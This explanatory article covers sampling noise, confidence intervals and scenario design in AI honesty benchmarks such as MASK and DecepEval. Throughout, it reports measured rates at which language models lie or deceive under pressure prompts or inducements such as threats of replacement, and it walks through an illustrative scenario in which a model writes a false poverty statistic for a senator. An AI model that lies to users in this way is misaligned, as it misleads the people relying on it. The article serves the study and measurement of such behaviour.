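# Sample size and statistical noise in honesty benchmark scores across model checkpoints

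## How an honesty score is made

An honesty benchmark tests how often a language model states things it does not believe. The tester puts the model into scenarios, most of which give it some reason to lie, and the model's honesty score is the share in which it does not lie. Developers can run the test on successive checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, or only on the checkpoint they release.

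Suppose a model scores 90% on 100 scenarios, then 85% when its developer runs it on 500. Some weeks later, a new checkpoint scores 88% on the same 500. The drop from 90% to 85% can't be a decline in honesty, because the model didn't change, although on a chart the three scores would look like a decline and a partial recovery. Either the larger set is harder, or the model happened to respond differently. If the score can move five points with no change in the model, the later three-point rise may also be chance. Finding out whether it is requires knowing what goes into the score.

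### Honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from being mistaken by comparing what a model believes (B), what it states (S) and what is true (T). The model is inaccurate when B differs from T. It lies when S differs from B and it intends the receiver to take S as true. A model with a false belief can therefore state that belief honestly, or lie by saying something that happens to be correct.

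Ren and colleagues avoid the disputed question of whether language models believe anything by using a working definition. They treat an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it repeatedly when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, and if its answers to related questions are consistent with it.

Many tests that developers have presented as honesty tests compare B with T and leave S out. The best known is TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, which *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception benchmarks, classifies as a test of factual accuracy and hallucination. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. Scores on an accuracy test can therefore rise from one release to the next because the later models know more, even if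 they lie just as readily.

### From pressure prompt to verdict

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, released MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) in March 2025. Each scenario has a proposition with one value left blank (a yes or no, or a number), the true value, a pressure prompt, and usually some neutral questions about the same fact. People wrote the pressure prompts because machine-written ones had turned out poor and repetitive. Live Science's *AI models will lie to you to achieve their goals* describes one that cast the model as an email assistant to a founder of the Fyre Festival, a fraudulent luxury music festival in the Bahamas.

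Ren and colleagues include a proposition about whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The true rate was 11.4%. In a pressure prompt invented here for illustration, the model is a speechwriter for a senator who wants to tell voters that poverty has almost vanished and asks for a paragraph for tonight.

1. The tester runs the pressure prompt once. The model writes a paragraph with the line that in 2020 fewer than one American in twenty lived in poverty.
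2. The tester asks the model, with no senator in sight, whether the 2020 poverty rate was above 5%. The tester puts this question three times, and the model says yes each time. Two related questions follow, say whether more than 20 million Americans were poor that year, and whether the rate was nearer to one in ten or one in fifty. The model answers "yes" and "one in ten". Both answers fit, so the model has a belief.
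3. A second language model, the grader, reads the responses and fills the slot in the proposition for each. The belief comes out as "above 5%", the speech as "not above 5%".
4. A few lines of code compare the two values. They differ, and the verdict is a lie.

The true rate of 11.4% affects only the separate accuracy score, not that verdict. The model scores well on accuracy here because its belief was right.

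Other responses to the same scenario would have been scored differently. A paragraph that praises food assistance without giving a figure leaves the slot empty, and the pipeline records an evasion. A hedge such as "some people say" also leaves it empty, but "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a claim. If the model had answered "no" to one of the three direct questions, the pipeline would have recorded no belief, and nothing in the speech could have counted as a lie. A model that believed the rate was 4% and wrote that would have been honest but inaccurate.

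Two details of the procedure affect what the score can detect. In one of MASK's six scenario types, the prompt supplies the relevant fact, so there are no belief questions. This type makes up 27% of the held-out set, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *MASK*. Each scenario also has only one proposition, so if the speechwriter gives the correct poverty rate and then makes up a study to go with it, MASK counts the response as honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models responding to MASK prompts often lie about something other than the chosen proposition. The same paper considers this undercount less of a problem when only comparing models, since a difference between them would probably still show.

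The grader only fills in the slot and does not decide whether a response is a lie. Ren and colleagues gave it this narrower job after finding that a language model was unreliable when asked directly for that judgement, though the grader sometimes fills in the slot incorrectly too.

### The scoring rule and the number of scenarios

Every scenario ends as honest, as a lie, or as neither. The honesty score is

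honesty score = 1 − P(lie),

where P(lie), the lie rate, is the share of all scenarios that ended as a lie. Evasions and cases without a consistent belief therefore count in the model's favour. In the 2025 results Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest in 47.6% of scenarios and lied in 26.6%, which gives a score of 73.4%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was honest in only 13.9% and lied in 13.1%. Its score is 86.9%, well above Claude's, because in the remaining 73% of scenarios it evaded or had no stable belief. A score can therefore rise with no increase in truthful answers.

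Some testers also report a normalized score, which leaves out the scenarios in which the model has no belief. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's risk assessment of a coding model, gives both scores. Without its visible reasoning, the model had an honesty score of 52.6% on MASK and a normalized score of 44.8%. These figures imply that about 860 of the 1,000 scenarios stayed in the normalized calculation. The scenarios left out differ for every model, so two models' normalized scores are based on somewhat different sets of scenarios even when both testers started from the same file.

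MASK has 1,000 public scenarios and 500 that its makers hold back to detect whether a model has learned the public ones. The 2025 paper used all 1,500. Scale Labs ranks models on the 500 held-back scenarios, while Meta used the 1,000 public ones. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also used the public ones, but reports the lie rate instead of the honesty score. A "MASK score" can therefore be based on 500, 1,000 or 1,500 scenarios. The paper's results for 30 models are now out of date. Its ten headline models lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of scenarios, and the best honesty scores on the Scale Labs leaderboard have since reached about 96%.

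Other tests measure dishonesty differently. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* uses a variant called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models as agents that use tools, write code and work through long tasks. Each task has a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive, such as a threat of replacement. DecepEval needs no belief questions because the task materials contain the relevant facts, and a grader checks whether the agent misrepresents them. *DECOR* (2026) uses 600 items from the DeceptionBench test, on which human annotators marked the model's reasoning and its final response separately.

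| Test | Source | Scenarios | What the headline figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Ren and colleagues | 1,000 public, 500 held out | Share without a lie; evasion and "no belief" count as not lying |
| MASK-Rectified | xAI | Not stated | Share with a lie, leaving out obvious role-play |
| DecepEval | Xu and colleagues | 1,532, each in two versions | Share of runs that the grader calls deceptive, for each version |
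| DeceptionBench, annotated subset | *DECOR* | 600 | Share marked deceptive, averaged over reasoning and response |

The choice of test can affect an honesty score far more than noise does. xAI reports a lie rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 on MASK-Rectified. Xu and colleagues tested the same model on long tasks and found deception in 3.09% of the neutral versions and 99.64% of the versions with an inducement. The definition of deception can also change the score greatly within a single test. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software work, reports that GPT-5.5 has a rate of 2.50% for active deception and 44.17% for passive deception. Because a lie rate depends on the scenarios and the counting rule as well as the model, a comparison over time makes sense only if the scenarios and the counting rule stay the same.

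### This list of scenarios, or all scenarios like them

Even with the same kind of scenarios and the same rule, the score would vary if the test were repeated. This variation is called sampling noise, and it has two parts. Scenario noise comes from which scenarios the tester used. Another 500 scenarios of the same kind would contain a few more, or a few fewer, in which the model lies. Response noise comes from which responses the model happened to give. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so it can lie in a scenario on one try and tell the truth on the next.

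MASK scores have substantial response noise. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a scenario as a lie if the model lied on any of the ten tries. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate from 26.6% to 42.1%, so the model lied on some tries but not others in at least about 15% of the scenarios. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes more generally that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

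The standard error measures this noise as the typical distance between a measured score and the true value it estimates. A 95% confidence interval is usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If one repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

The "true value" in these definitions can mean either how the model does on this particular list of scenarios or how it would do on all scenarios of this kind, of which the list is a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, treats these as separate quantities. For tests with right and wrong answers, it calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

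If the scores of 90% and 85% in the opening example each describe only their own list, both can be exactly right, and the model simply did better on the 100 scenarios than on the 500. The scores conflict only if both are estimates of the model's score on all such scenarios. In that case, one has to ask whether chance could explain the five-point difference.

The two readings also need different standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines the questions of a test as random draws from an endless supply of similar questions, and splits the variance of the score in two. In terms of honesty, let x be the model's chance of not lying in a given scenario. Let V be the variance of x from scenario to scenario, and let R be the average of x(1 − x), which is the variance that comes from the model's own randomness within a scenario. With n independent scenarios, each run once,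 the squared standard error is

(V + R) / n for all scenarios of this kind, and

R / n for this list alone.

The second line omits V because the list of scenarios is fixed, so no others could have appeared in it. Both lines include R because the model could have responded differently in either case.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 scenarios. The model never lies in 400 of them, always lies in 50, and lies half the time in the other 50. The expected score is 85%, R is 0.025, and V is 0.1025. For these 500 scenarios alone, the standard error is √(0.025 / 500), or about 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 85% ± 1.4 points. For all scenarios of this kind, the standard error is √(0.1275 / 500), or about 1.6 points, and the interval is 85% ± 3.1 points, more than twice as wide.

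Running every scenario many times and averaging would shrink R towards zero and make the score on this list almost exact. It would not reduce V, which by itself contributes a standard error of 1.4 points here. Only more scenarios can reduce that error. A tester who repeats a short list a hundred times therefore gets a very precise answer to the first question but still a rather imprecise answer to the second. A new checkpoint can also be clearly better on the list while its lead on scenarios in general remains uncertain. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, notes that this is true of some pairs of models.

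It is not always clear which kind of noise a published interval measures. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, the top model scores 96.28% ± 0.41 on 500 scenarios. If a model behaved the same way in each scenario every time, an interval for the wider population of scenarios would be about ± 1.7 points at that score, roughly four times as wide. Claude Sonnet 4 has nearly the same score, 95.33%, but an interval of ± 2.29. Scenario noise could hardly differ that much between two models with such similar scores on the same list. Scale Labs does not explain how it computes the intervals, but widths this uneven would be expected if they came from the spread of a few repeated runs. In that case, the intervals measure response noise and do not cover scenarios outside the list.

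Scale Labs says that contributors wrote the MASK prompts adversarially against seven 2024 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and that about 65% of the prompts survived the filters. "All scenarios of this kind" therefore means every prompt that such contributors might have written against those models and that would have passed the same filters. An interval that allows for scenario noise covers those prompts, but it doesn't show how often the model lies in ordinary use, where most people are not trying to make it lie.

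## How far a score moves when the number of scenarios changes

With one run per scenario, a tester cannot tell scenario noise from response noise, but the size of the two together follows from the score alone. Write p for the true honesty score on all scenarios of a given kind, and count each scenario as 1 if the model does not lie and 0 if it does. The count is 1 with probability p, which puts it 1 − p away from the average, and 0 with probability 1 − p, which puts it p away. The variance is the average of the squared distances:

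p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent scenarios add up, so the number of scenarios without a lie, out of n, has a variance of np(1 − p). The honesty score is that number divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The 85% model in the earlier example fits this formula. Its V of 0.1025 and R of 0.025 add up to 0.1275, which is 0.85 × 0.15.

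Nobody knows p in practice, so testers use the measured score instead, as Miller does. He also recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. Few benchmark papers do. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% half-width. The table shows it in percentage points.

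| True honesty score | 50 scenarios | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±13.9 | ±9.8 | ±6.9 | ±4.4 | ±3.1 |
| 90% | ±8.3 | ±5.9 | ±4.2 | ±2.6 | ±1.9 |
| 99% | ±2.8 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 | ±0.9 | ±0.6 |

If the scenarios are independent, a model with a true score of 90% will usually score between 84% and 96% on 100 of them. The range is wider when scenarios resemble one another.

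Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scenarios, so halving it takes four times as many. At a score of 90%, the half-width falls from 8.3 points with 50 scenarios to 4.2 with 200, and halving it again takes 800. A half-width of 1 point would take about 3,460 scenarios, more than twice as many as MASK has in total.

The noise in the bottom row looks reassuringly small, partly because it is compared with the score rather than the lie rate. A half-width of 0.6 points is tiny next to a score of 99% but large next to a lie rate of 1%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues in its subtitle for setting the margin of error relative to the size of the proportion. A tester needs those same 3,460 scenarios to measure a 10% lie rate to within a tenth of its value, and about 38,000 to do the same for a 1% lie rate.

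One can check the formula against real test results by drawing many subsets from a large pool of items and measuring how much the score moves. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) did something close to this to choose the length of a code-understanding test. It resampled sets of various sizes from about 1,700 items and settled on 800 as enough to keep a stronger model ahead of a weaker one. At that size, the choice of items contributed noise of about 1.5 points for each model. This roughly agrees with the formula, which gives 1.5 points for a score of 25% and 1.8 for a score of 50%. Randomness in the models' answers contributed only about 0.2 points, but the evaluation averaged up to 100 answers per item, which removes most of that noise. An honesty test that runs each pressure prompt once does not reduce response noise in this way.

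### Adding scenarios and replacing them

Suppose a developer tests a model on n scenarios and later on a larger number, N. How much the two scores can differ by chance depends on whether the N scenarios include the original n.

If the sets have no scenario in common, the two scores are independent. The variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so it is

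p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/N = p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/N).

The other case is that the developer keeps the first n results and adds N − n new scenarios. Let a be the score on the first n and b the score on the new ones. The score on the full set is then (na + (N − n)b)/N, and subtracting it from a leaves

((N − n)/N) × (a − b).

The scores a and b come from different scenarios, so a − b has the variance p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/(N − n)), which simplifies to p(1 − p) × N/(n(N − n)). Multiplying by the square of (N − n)/N gives the variance of the difference between the small set's score and the full set's score:

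p(1 − p) × (N − n)/(nN) = p(1 − p)(1/n − 1/N).

The plus sign has become a minus sign because both scores include the first n results, so the noise in the two scores partly cancels. If N were equal to n, the difference would be zero because both scores would use the same results.

In the opening example, the scores were 90% on 100 scenarios and 85% on 500. If the true score is 85%, p(1 − p) is 0.1275.

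- If the 500 contain the 100, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1275 × 0.008), or 3.2 points, and the 95% limit is 6.3 points.
- If the sets are separate, it is √(0.1275 × 0.012), or 3.9 points, and the limit is 7.7 points.

A five-point drop is within both limits. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 12% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. A drop from 90% to 80% would have exceeded both limits.

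The first case can also be read as a comparison between old and new scenarios. Subtracting the 90 honest results out of 100 from the 425 out of 500 leaves 335 out of 400 for the added scenarios, or 83.75%. The gap between 90% and 83.75% is larger than the five-point difference between the headline scores, but its standard error (4.0 points) is larger in proportion, so the test gives the same result. Splitting the results is more useful than comparing the headline scores because it isolates the 400 scenarios that could have caused the change.

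Developers do not always keep the old results. If they run all 500 scenarios afresh, including the original 100, the scenario noise on the shared part still cancels but the response noise does not. The variance is then

V(1/n − 1/N) + R(1/n + 1/N).

With the earlier values of V and R, this gives a limit of 6.6 points, which is between the other two limits. If a model always responds the same way in a given scenario, R is zero and rerunning the scenarios does not change the score.

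A tester can use these limits to check whether chance alone could explain a change in score, but not to confirm that chance caused it. A five-point drop could also occur because the 400 added scenarios are slightly harder than the first 100.

### Small sets and scores near 100%

The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, assumes that the average of the outcomes follows a bell curve. Under the central limit theorem, this approximation improves as the number of independent outcomes grows. One weakness is that the interval is symmetric, although a score of 98% has far more room below it than above. Another is that it takes its standard error from the measured score, so a score pushed toward 100% by luck also gets an interval that is too narrow.

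Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are unreliable near the ends of the scale. A model that lies in one of 50 scenarios scores 98%, with an interval from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%. A model that lies in none of them scores 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found both faults in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics test with 15. It also gives the score above which the interval extends past 100%. With 100 scenarios, that score is 96.3%, although a perfect score is an exception because its interval has no width.

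These absurd intervals are symptoms of a more general failure to include the true value often enough. If a model with a true score of 99% is tested repeatedly on sets of 50 scenarios, it will tell no lies in about 60% of the tests. In each of those tests the interval will be the single point 100%, which excludes the true score. The "95%" interval therefore covers the true score less than 40% of the time.

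Bowyer and colleagues measured the failure across the whole range of scores. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. It did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average moves, also contained the true score too rarely. Intervals from two other methods contained it about as often as stated, even in very small tests.

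One of them is the Wilson interval, from 1927. The Wald interval asks how far the truth may lie from the measured score and uses the measured score's own standard error. Wilson's method goes through the possible values of p one at a time and keeps those from which the measured score is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with each standard error calculated from that p. For a measured score s and z = 1.96, the limits are the two solutions of

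(s − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/n,

and solving the quadratic gives

centre = (s + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval's centre is shifted from the measured score s towards 50%, and its half-width stays above zero even when s is 100%. For 90 honest results in 100 scenarios, the Wilson interval is 82.6% to 94.5%, while the usual interval is 84.1% to 95.9%.

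The other method is Bayesian and starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p seems before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat all values from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After h honest results and l lies, the plausibility of each value follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + h and 1 + l, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 90 honest results and 10 lies, it runs from 82.5% to 94.4%, almost the same as Wilson's interval.

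Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual objection to Bayesian intervals, that the prior is arbitrary, by drawing the true scores from narrower ranges while still using the flat prior. In small tests the intervals came out too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and the problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

Arawjo ran a harsher simulation, with 15 to 100 items and twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, more than half of them within ten percentage points of either end. These conditions are closer to those of an honesty test on a model that rarely lies. The usual interval contained the true rate 69.1% of the time with 15 items and 91.3% with 100, but only 16.6% of the time at the worst combination of rate and sample size. The Wilson interval's average coverage was between 94.6% and 96.0% at every sample size, and its lowest coverage was 90.8%.

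An older alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities, and its coverage never fell below 95.0%. That guarantee requires a wider interval, averaging about 23 points in Arawjo's simulation against 21 for Wilson. Arawjo recommends Wilson, as do several of the statisticians cited in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes a shortcut by Agresti and Coull, simple enough to do by hand, that adds two successes and two failures to the results before applying the usual formula.

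For a score of 96% on 500 scenarios, the size of MASK's held-out set, the usual interval is 94.3% to 97.7% and Wilson's is 93.9% to 97.4%, a difference too small to change any decision. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual interval is fine with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends it for large question sets, so they mostly disagree about how large a set must be. But testers often break a benchmark into parts. MASK's six scenario types average about 83 held-out scenarios each, and the usual formula does badly on sets that small. Since the Wilson interval is no harder to compute and does no worse on large sets, there is little reason to use the usual one.

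### No lies at all

Honesty tests on recent models sometimes find very few lies, and a small test may find none even if the model does sometimes lie. A model with a true lie rate of q has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent scenarios without lying. For 100 scenarios, this chance is 37% at a lie rate of 1%, 13% at 2%, and 4.8% at 3%. It is therefore unsurprising for a model that lies 1% of the time to tell no lies in 100 scenarios, and the lie rate has to reach about 3% before the chance of this falls to one in twenty.

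Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for q gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is a one-sided limit, so the entire 5% risk is of underestimating the lie rate. The two-sided intervals split the risk between underestimating and overestimating it, so their upper ends are a little higher.

| Scenarios, none with a lie | One-sided 95% limit on the lie rate | Upper end of Wilson interval | Upper end of Bayesian interval |
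|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A developer who wants to claim a lie rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 scenarios without a single lie.

Some studies of other behaviours already report zeros this way. In *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for formatting errors in generated text, one model made no errors of one kind on 180 prompts, and the paper gives the error rate as 0.0% with a Wilson interval up to 2.1%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which studies when chatbots step in to protect a user, has only 30 observations per condition, so the interval reaches 11.4% even where a behaviour never appeared.

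Those two intervals look alike but cover different things. In *LatentMD* the prompts are a random draw from a larger pool, so the interval also applies to prompts outside the set. *Not the Same Protector* used one written case throughout, and it warns that its intervals cannot support conclusions about other situations. Likewise, thirty honest responses to one pressure prompt would limit the plausible lie rate for that prompt but give almost no information about the rate for another prompt.

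### When the added scenarios are harder

Everything so far has the new scenarios coming from the same source as the old. Often they don't. A developer may write the first 100 quickly and then commission 400 with more skilful pressure, or add a category that the first set lacked. Suppose the model's score is 92% on the first 100 and 80% on the other 400. The score on the full set is

(100 × 92% + 400 × 80%) / 500 = 82.4%.

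The headline score fell by 9.6 points, from 92% to 82.4%, although the model did not change. The drop exceeds the noise limit of 6.7 points for a nested set at this score, so the earlier test correctly rejects chance as the explanation. A reader who saw only the two headline scores might conclude that the model had become less honest, but it still scores 92% on the old scenarios, so the drop came from the new ones. Adding more scenarios would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 82.4% more precise.

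Changing the mix of scenarios can shift a score substantially. Grok 4.5 rarely deceived in the neutral versions of DecepEval's tasks but nearly always did in the versions with an inducement. If a tester pooled the two versions in equal numbers, the deception rate would be about 51%. Raising the share of inducement tasks from 50% to 60% would add nearly ten percentage points.

The simplest remedy is to report each kind of scenario separately and compare scores only within the same kind. Bowyer and colleagues also give a statistical reason for this. Results from different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution, so a tester cannot treat all the questions as one large sample, and each sub-task needs its own interval.

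If a single number is necessary, the tester can fix the weight of each kind in advance and keep it fixed when the set changes. Suppose the old set had 80 easier scenarios and 20 harder ones, the new set has 100 and 400, and the model scores 92% on the easier kind and 80% on the harder kind in both. The raw scores are 89.6% and 82.4%. Giving the new results the old weights yields

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 80% = 89.6%,

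and the apparent decline is gone. Reweighting has a price in noise. With weights w, the variance of the combined score is the sum of w² × p(1 − p)/n over the kinds, and in this example the 95% half-width grows from 3.3 points to 4.3, because four fifths of the weight now rests on 100 scenarios. It also has a limit. If the first set had no harder scenarios at all, the old weights give them a weight of zero and the 400 additions drop out of the comparison. They can then serve only as a new baseline for later checkpoints.

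Reweighting requires the tester to know which kinds of scenarios there are and to label them consistently. A tester who moves from MASK's 1,000 public scenarios to the 500 held-out ones could start with its six scenario types. But two scenarios of the same type can still differ in how much pressure they put on the model to lie, and reweighting by type won't correct for that.

### Stopping when the score looks good

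The number of scenarios can also depend on the score itself. Suppose a model's true score is 85%. Its developer tests it on 100 scenarios and plans to stop and publish the score if it is at least 88%. If it's lower, the developer runs 400 more and publishes the score on all 500.

In about 25% of cases, the model happens to do well on the first 100 scenarios, the developer stops, and the published score is 89.5% on average. In the remaining cases, the developer runs 400 more scenarios, which dilute the bad start and leave the published score only slightly too low. Over many repetitions, the published score averages 85.9%. This average is too high, even though every response is genuine and the grader makes no mistakes, because the developer publishes lucky early scores unchanged but runs more scenarios after unlucky ones. The usual interval does not account for this because its formula applies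 only when the tester chooses n beforehand.

Checking a running score more often makes a false difference more likely to appear. Commercial websites have the same problem with A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to different visitors and compare the results. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, reproduce a dashboard from a test in which both versions were identical. The running result still crossed the 95% threshold for a real difference at one point, and anyone who had stopped the test there would have reported an improvement that didn't exist.

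The threshold's 5% false-alarm rate holds only for a single check after a fixed number of observations. Each further check is another chance for noise to push the result past the threshold, and the running result never stops fluctuating. Johari and colleagues note that the false-alarm rate reaches 100% for someone willing to continue indefinitely. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also notes that, with the common tests, a person who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually get one.

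With a finite number of looks, the false alarm rate is lower but still high. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which respondents chose between two profiles at random, so that no attribute had any effect. An analyst who tested one attribute after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, got a false alarm in about 35% of the simulations instead of 5%. A developer who wants to show that a model beats a 90% target could make the same mistake by watching the running score on an honesty test and stopping once it passes the target.

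Testers can remove the problem by fixing the number of scenarios before the test and publishing that number. This can be wasteful when scenarios are expensive to run, as they are for agents that work through long tasks, and testers have two other options.

The first is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each result, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. A tester can stop at any point, for any reason, and the last interval is still valid. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to benchmark questions. In the simulated survey, the tests built on this principle kept false alarms below 5%. Each interval must be wider than an ordinary one for the same number of scenarios. The method also doesn't correct the score itself, which is still too high on average if the tester stopped because it was high.

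The second option is to stop testing when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when the interval for the score is narrower than a chosen width, such as five points. In nine trial settings, with about 200 items and ten runs of each, this would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97%. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

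The method needs the scenarios to be in random order. If the easier scenarios come first in the file, stopping early leaves out the harder ones and raises the score, just as adding harder scenarios lowered it earlier. Inspect, the testing framework the tool works with, can shuffle the scenarios but doesn't by default.

When scores are near 100%, even a rule that stops the test once the confidence interval is narrow enough favours lucky runs. A Wilson interval becomes narrower than five points after 73 scenarios without a lie, but a single lie keeps it wider, so the test continues. A model with a true score of 97% has an 11% chance of telling no lies in 73 scenarios, and would then finish with a score of 100%.

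Pilditch anticipates part of this problem. When the measured rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so that rare events have more time to appear. He designed this safeguard for dangerous capabilities, where the rare event is a success, and it doesn't cover rates near 100%. A model that almost always tells the truth would therefore trigger it if the tester codes lies as 1 and honest responses as 0, but not if the coding is reversed.

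## Similar scenarios, repeated answers and grader errors

The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is right only if the n scenarios are independent and the grader marks every response correctly. Benchmarks often meet neither condition, and readers can't tell this from the number of scenarios reported with a score.

### Scenarios written from one template

A developer who needs 500 scenarios may write 50 stories and make ten versions of each by changing the company's name, the product or the sum of money. A model that lies to protect a company's share price in one version will probably lie in the others too, so ten versions of one story give less information than ten different stories.

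How much less depends on r, the correlation between the outcomes of two scenarios from the same group. If r is 0, the scenarios are as good as unrelated. If r is 1, a model either lies in every variant of a story or in none. For a group of m scenarios, the variance of the number without a lie is the sum of m separate variances, plus a covariance of r × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

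m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Without the correlation, the variance would be m × p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of scenarios by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With 500 scenarios in 50 groups of ten and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is about 135. At a score of 90%, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval grows from 2.6 points to 5.1.

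Adding new stories raises the effective sample size much more than adding variants of the same stories. Writing 20 variants of each story would double the test to 1,000 scenarios but raise the effective sample size only from 135 to 149, and no number of variants could raise it above 50/0.3, or about 167. If the developer had instead written 250 stories with two variants each, the test would still have 500 scenarios, but its effective sample size would be about 385.

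Nobody knows r in advance, but a tester can calculate the right standard error from the results without it. Let s be a scenario's outcome, counted as 1 or 0 as before, and let s̄ be the honesty score. The clustered standard error, which Miller takes over from the social sciences, is

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scenarios in the same group. When both scenarios in a pair come out the same way, the product is positive and adds to the total. When the outcomes are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If all groups are the same size, there is a shortcut: work out the score for each story, take the standard deviation of the 50 story scores, and divide it by √50.

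Miller computed both standard errors for three capability tests, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains the same math problems in ten languages. The last two columns follow from the ratios, assuming all groups in a test are the same size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Effective sample size | Implied r |
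|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 0.09 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. The correlations vary too widely for a tester to assume that one benchmark's value applies to another, especially that a capability test's value applies to an honesty test.

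In some honesty tests, groups of related scenarios are easy to see. DecepEval's 1,532 tasks each have two versions, so a tester who pools them has 1,532 groups, not 3,064 independent scenarios. The groups are harder to find in MASK. One contributor could write several pressure prompts, and one of the six scenario types, which checks whether a model repeats an earlier falsehood, builds on another type about well-known facts. Two scenarios about the same fact may well produce similar results.

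Every version of MASK contains all six types, so the types themselves are not groups in this sense. They would be groups if someone used the score to draw conclusions about kinds of pressure that MASK leaves out, and MASK would then provide only six observations.

### Running each scenario more than once

Repeated responses to one scenario are also a group, and usually a tightly correlated one. With V for scenario noise and R for response noise as before, a test that runs each of n scenarios K times and averages the results has the squared standard error

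(V + R/K) / n.

Running each question K times divides R, the average variance between runs of the same question, by K. It does not change V, the variance between questions in the chance of success. Miller gives an example where that chance is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third, four runs by half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller suggests raising K until R/K is small compared with V, then stopping.

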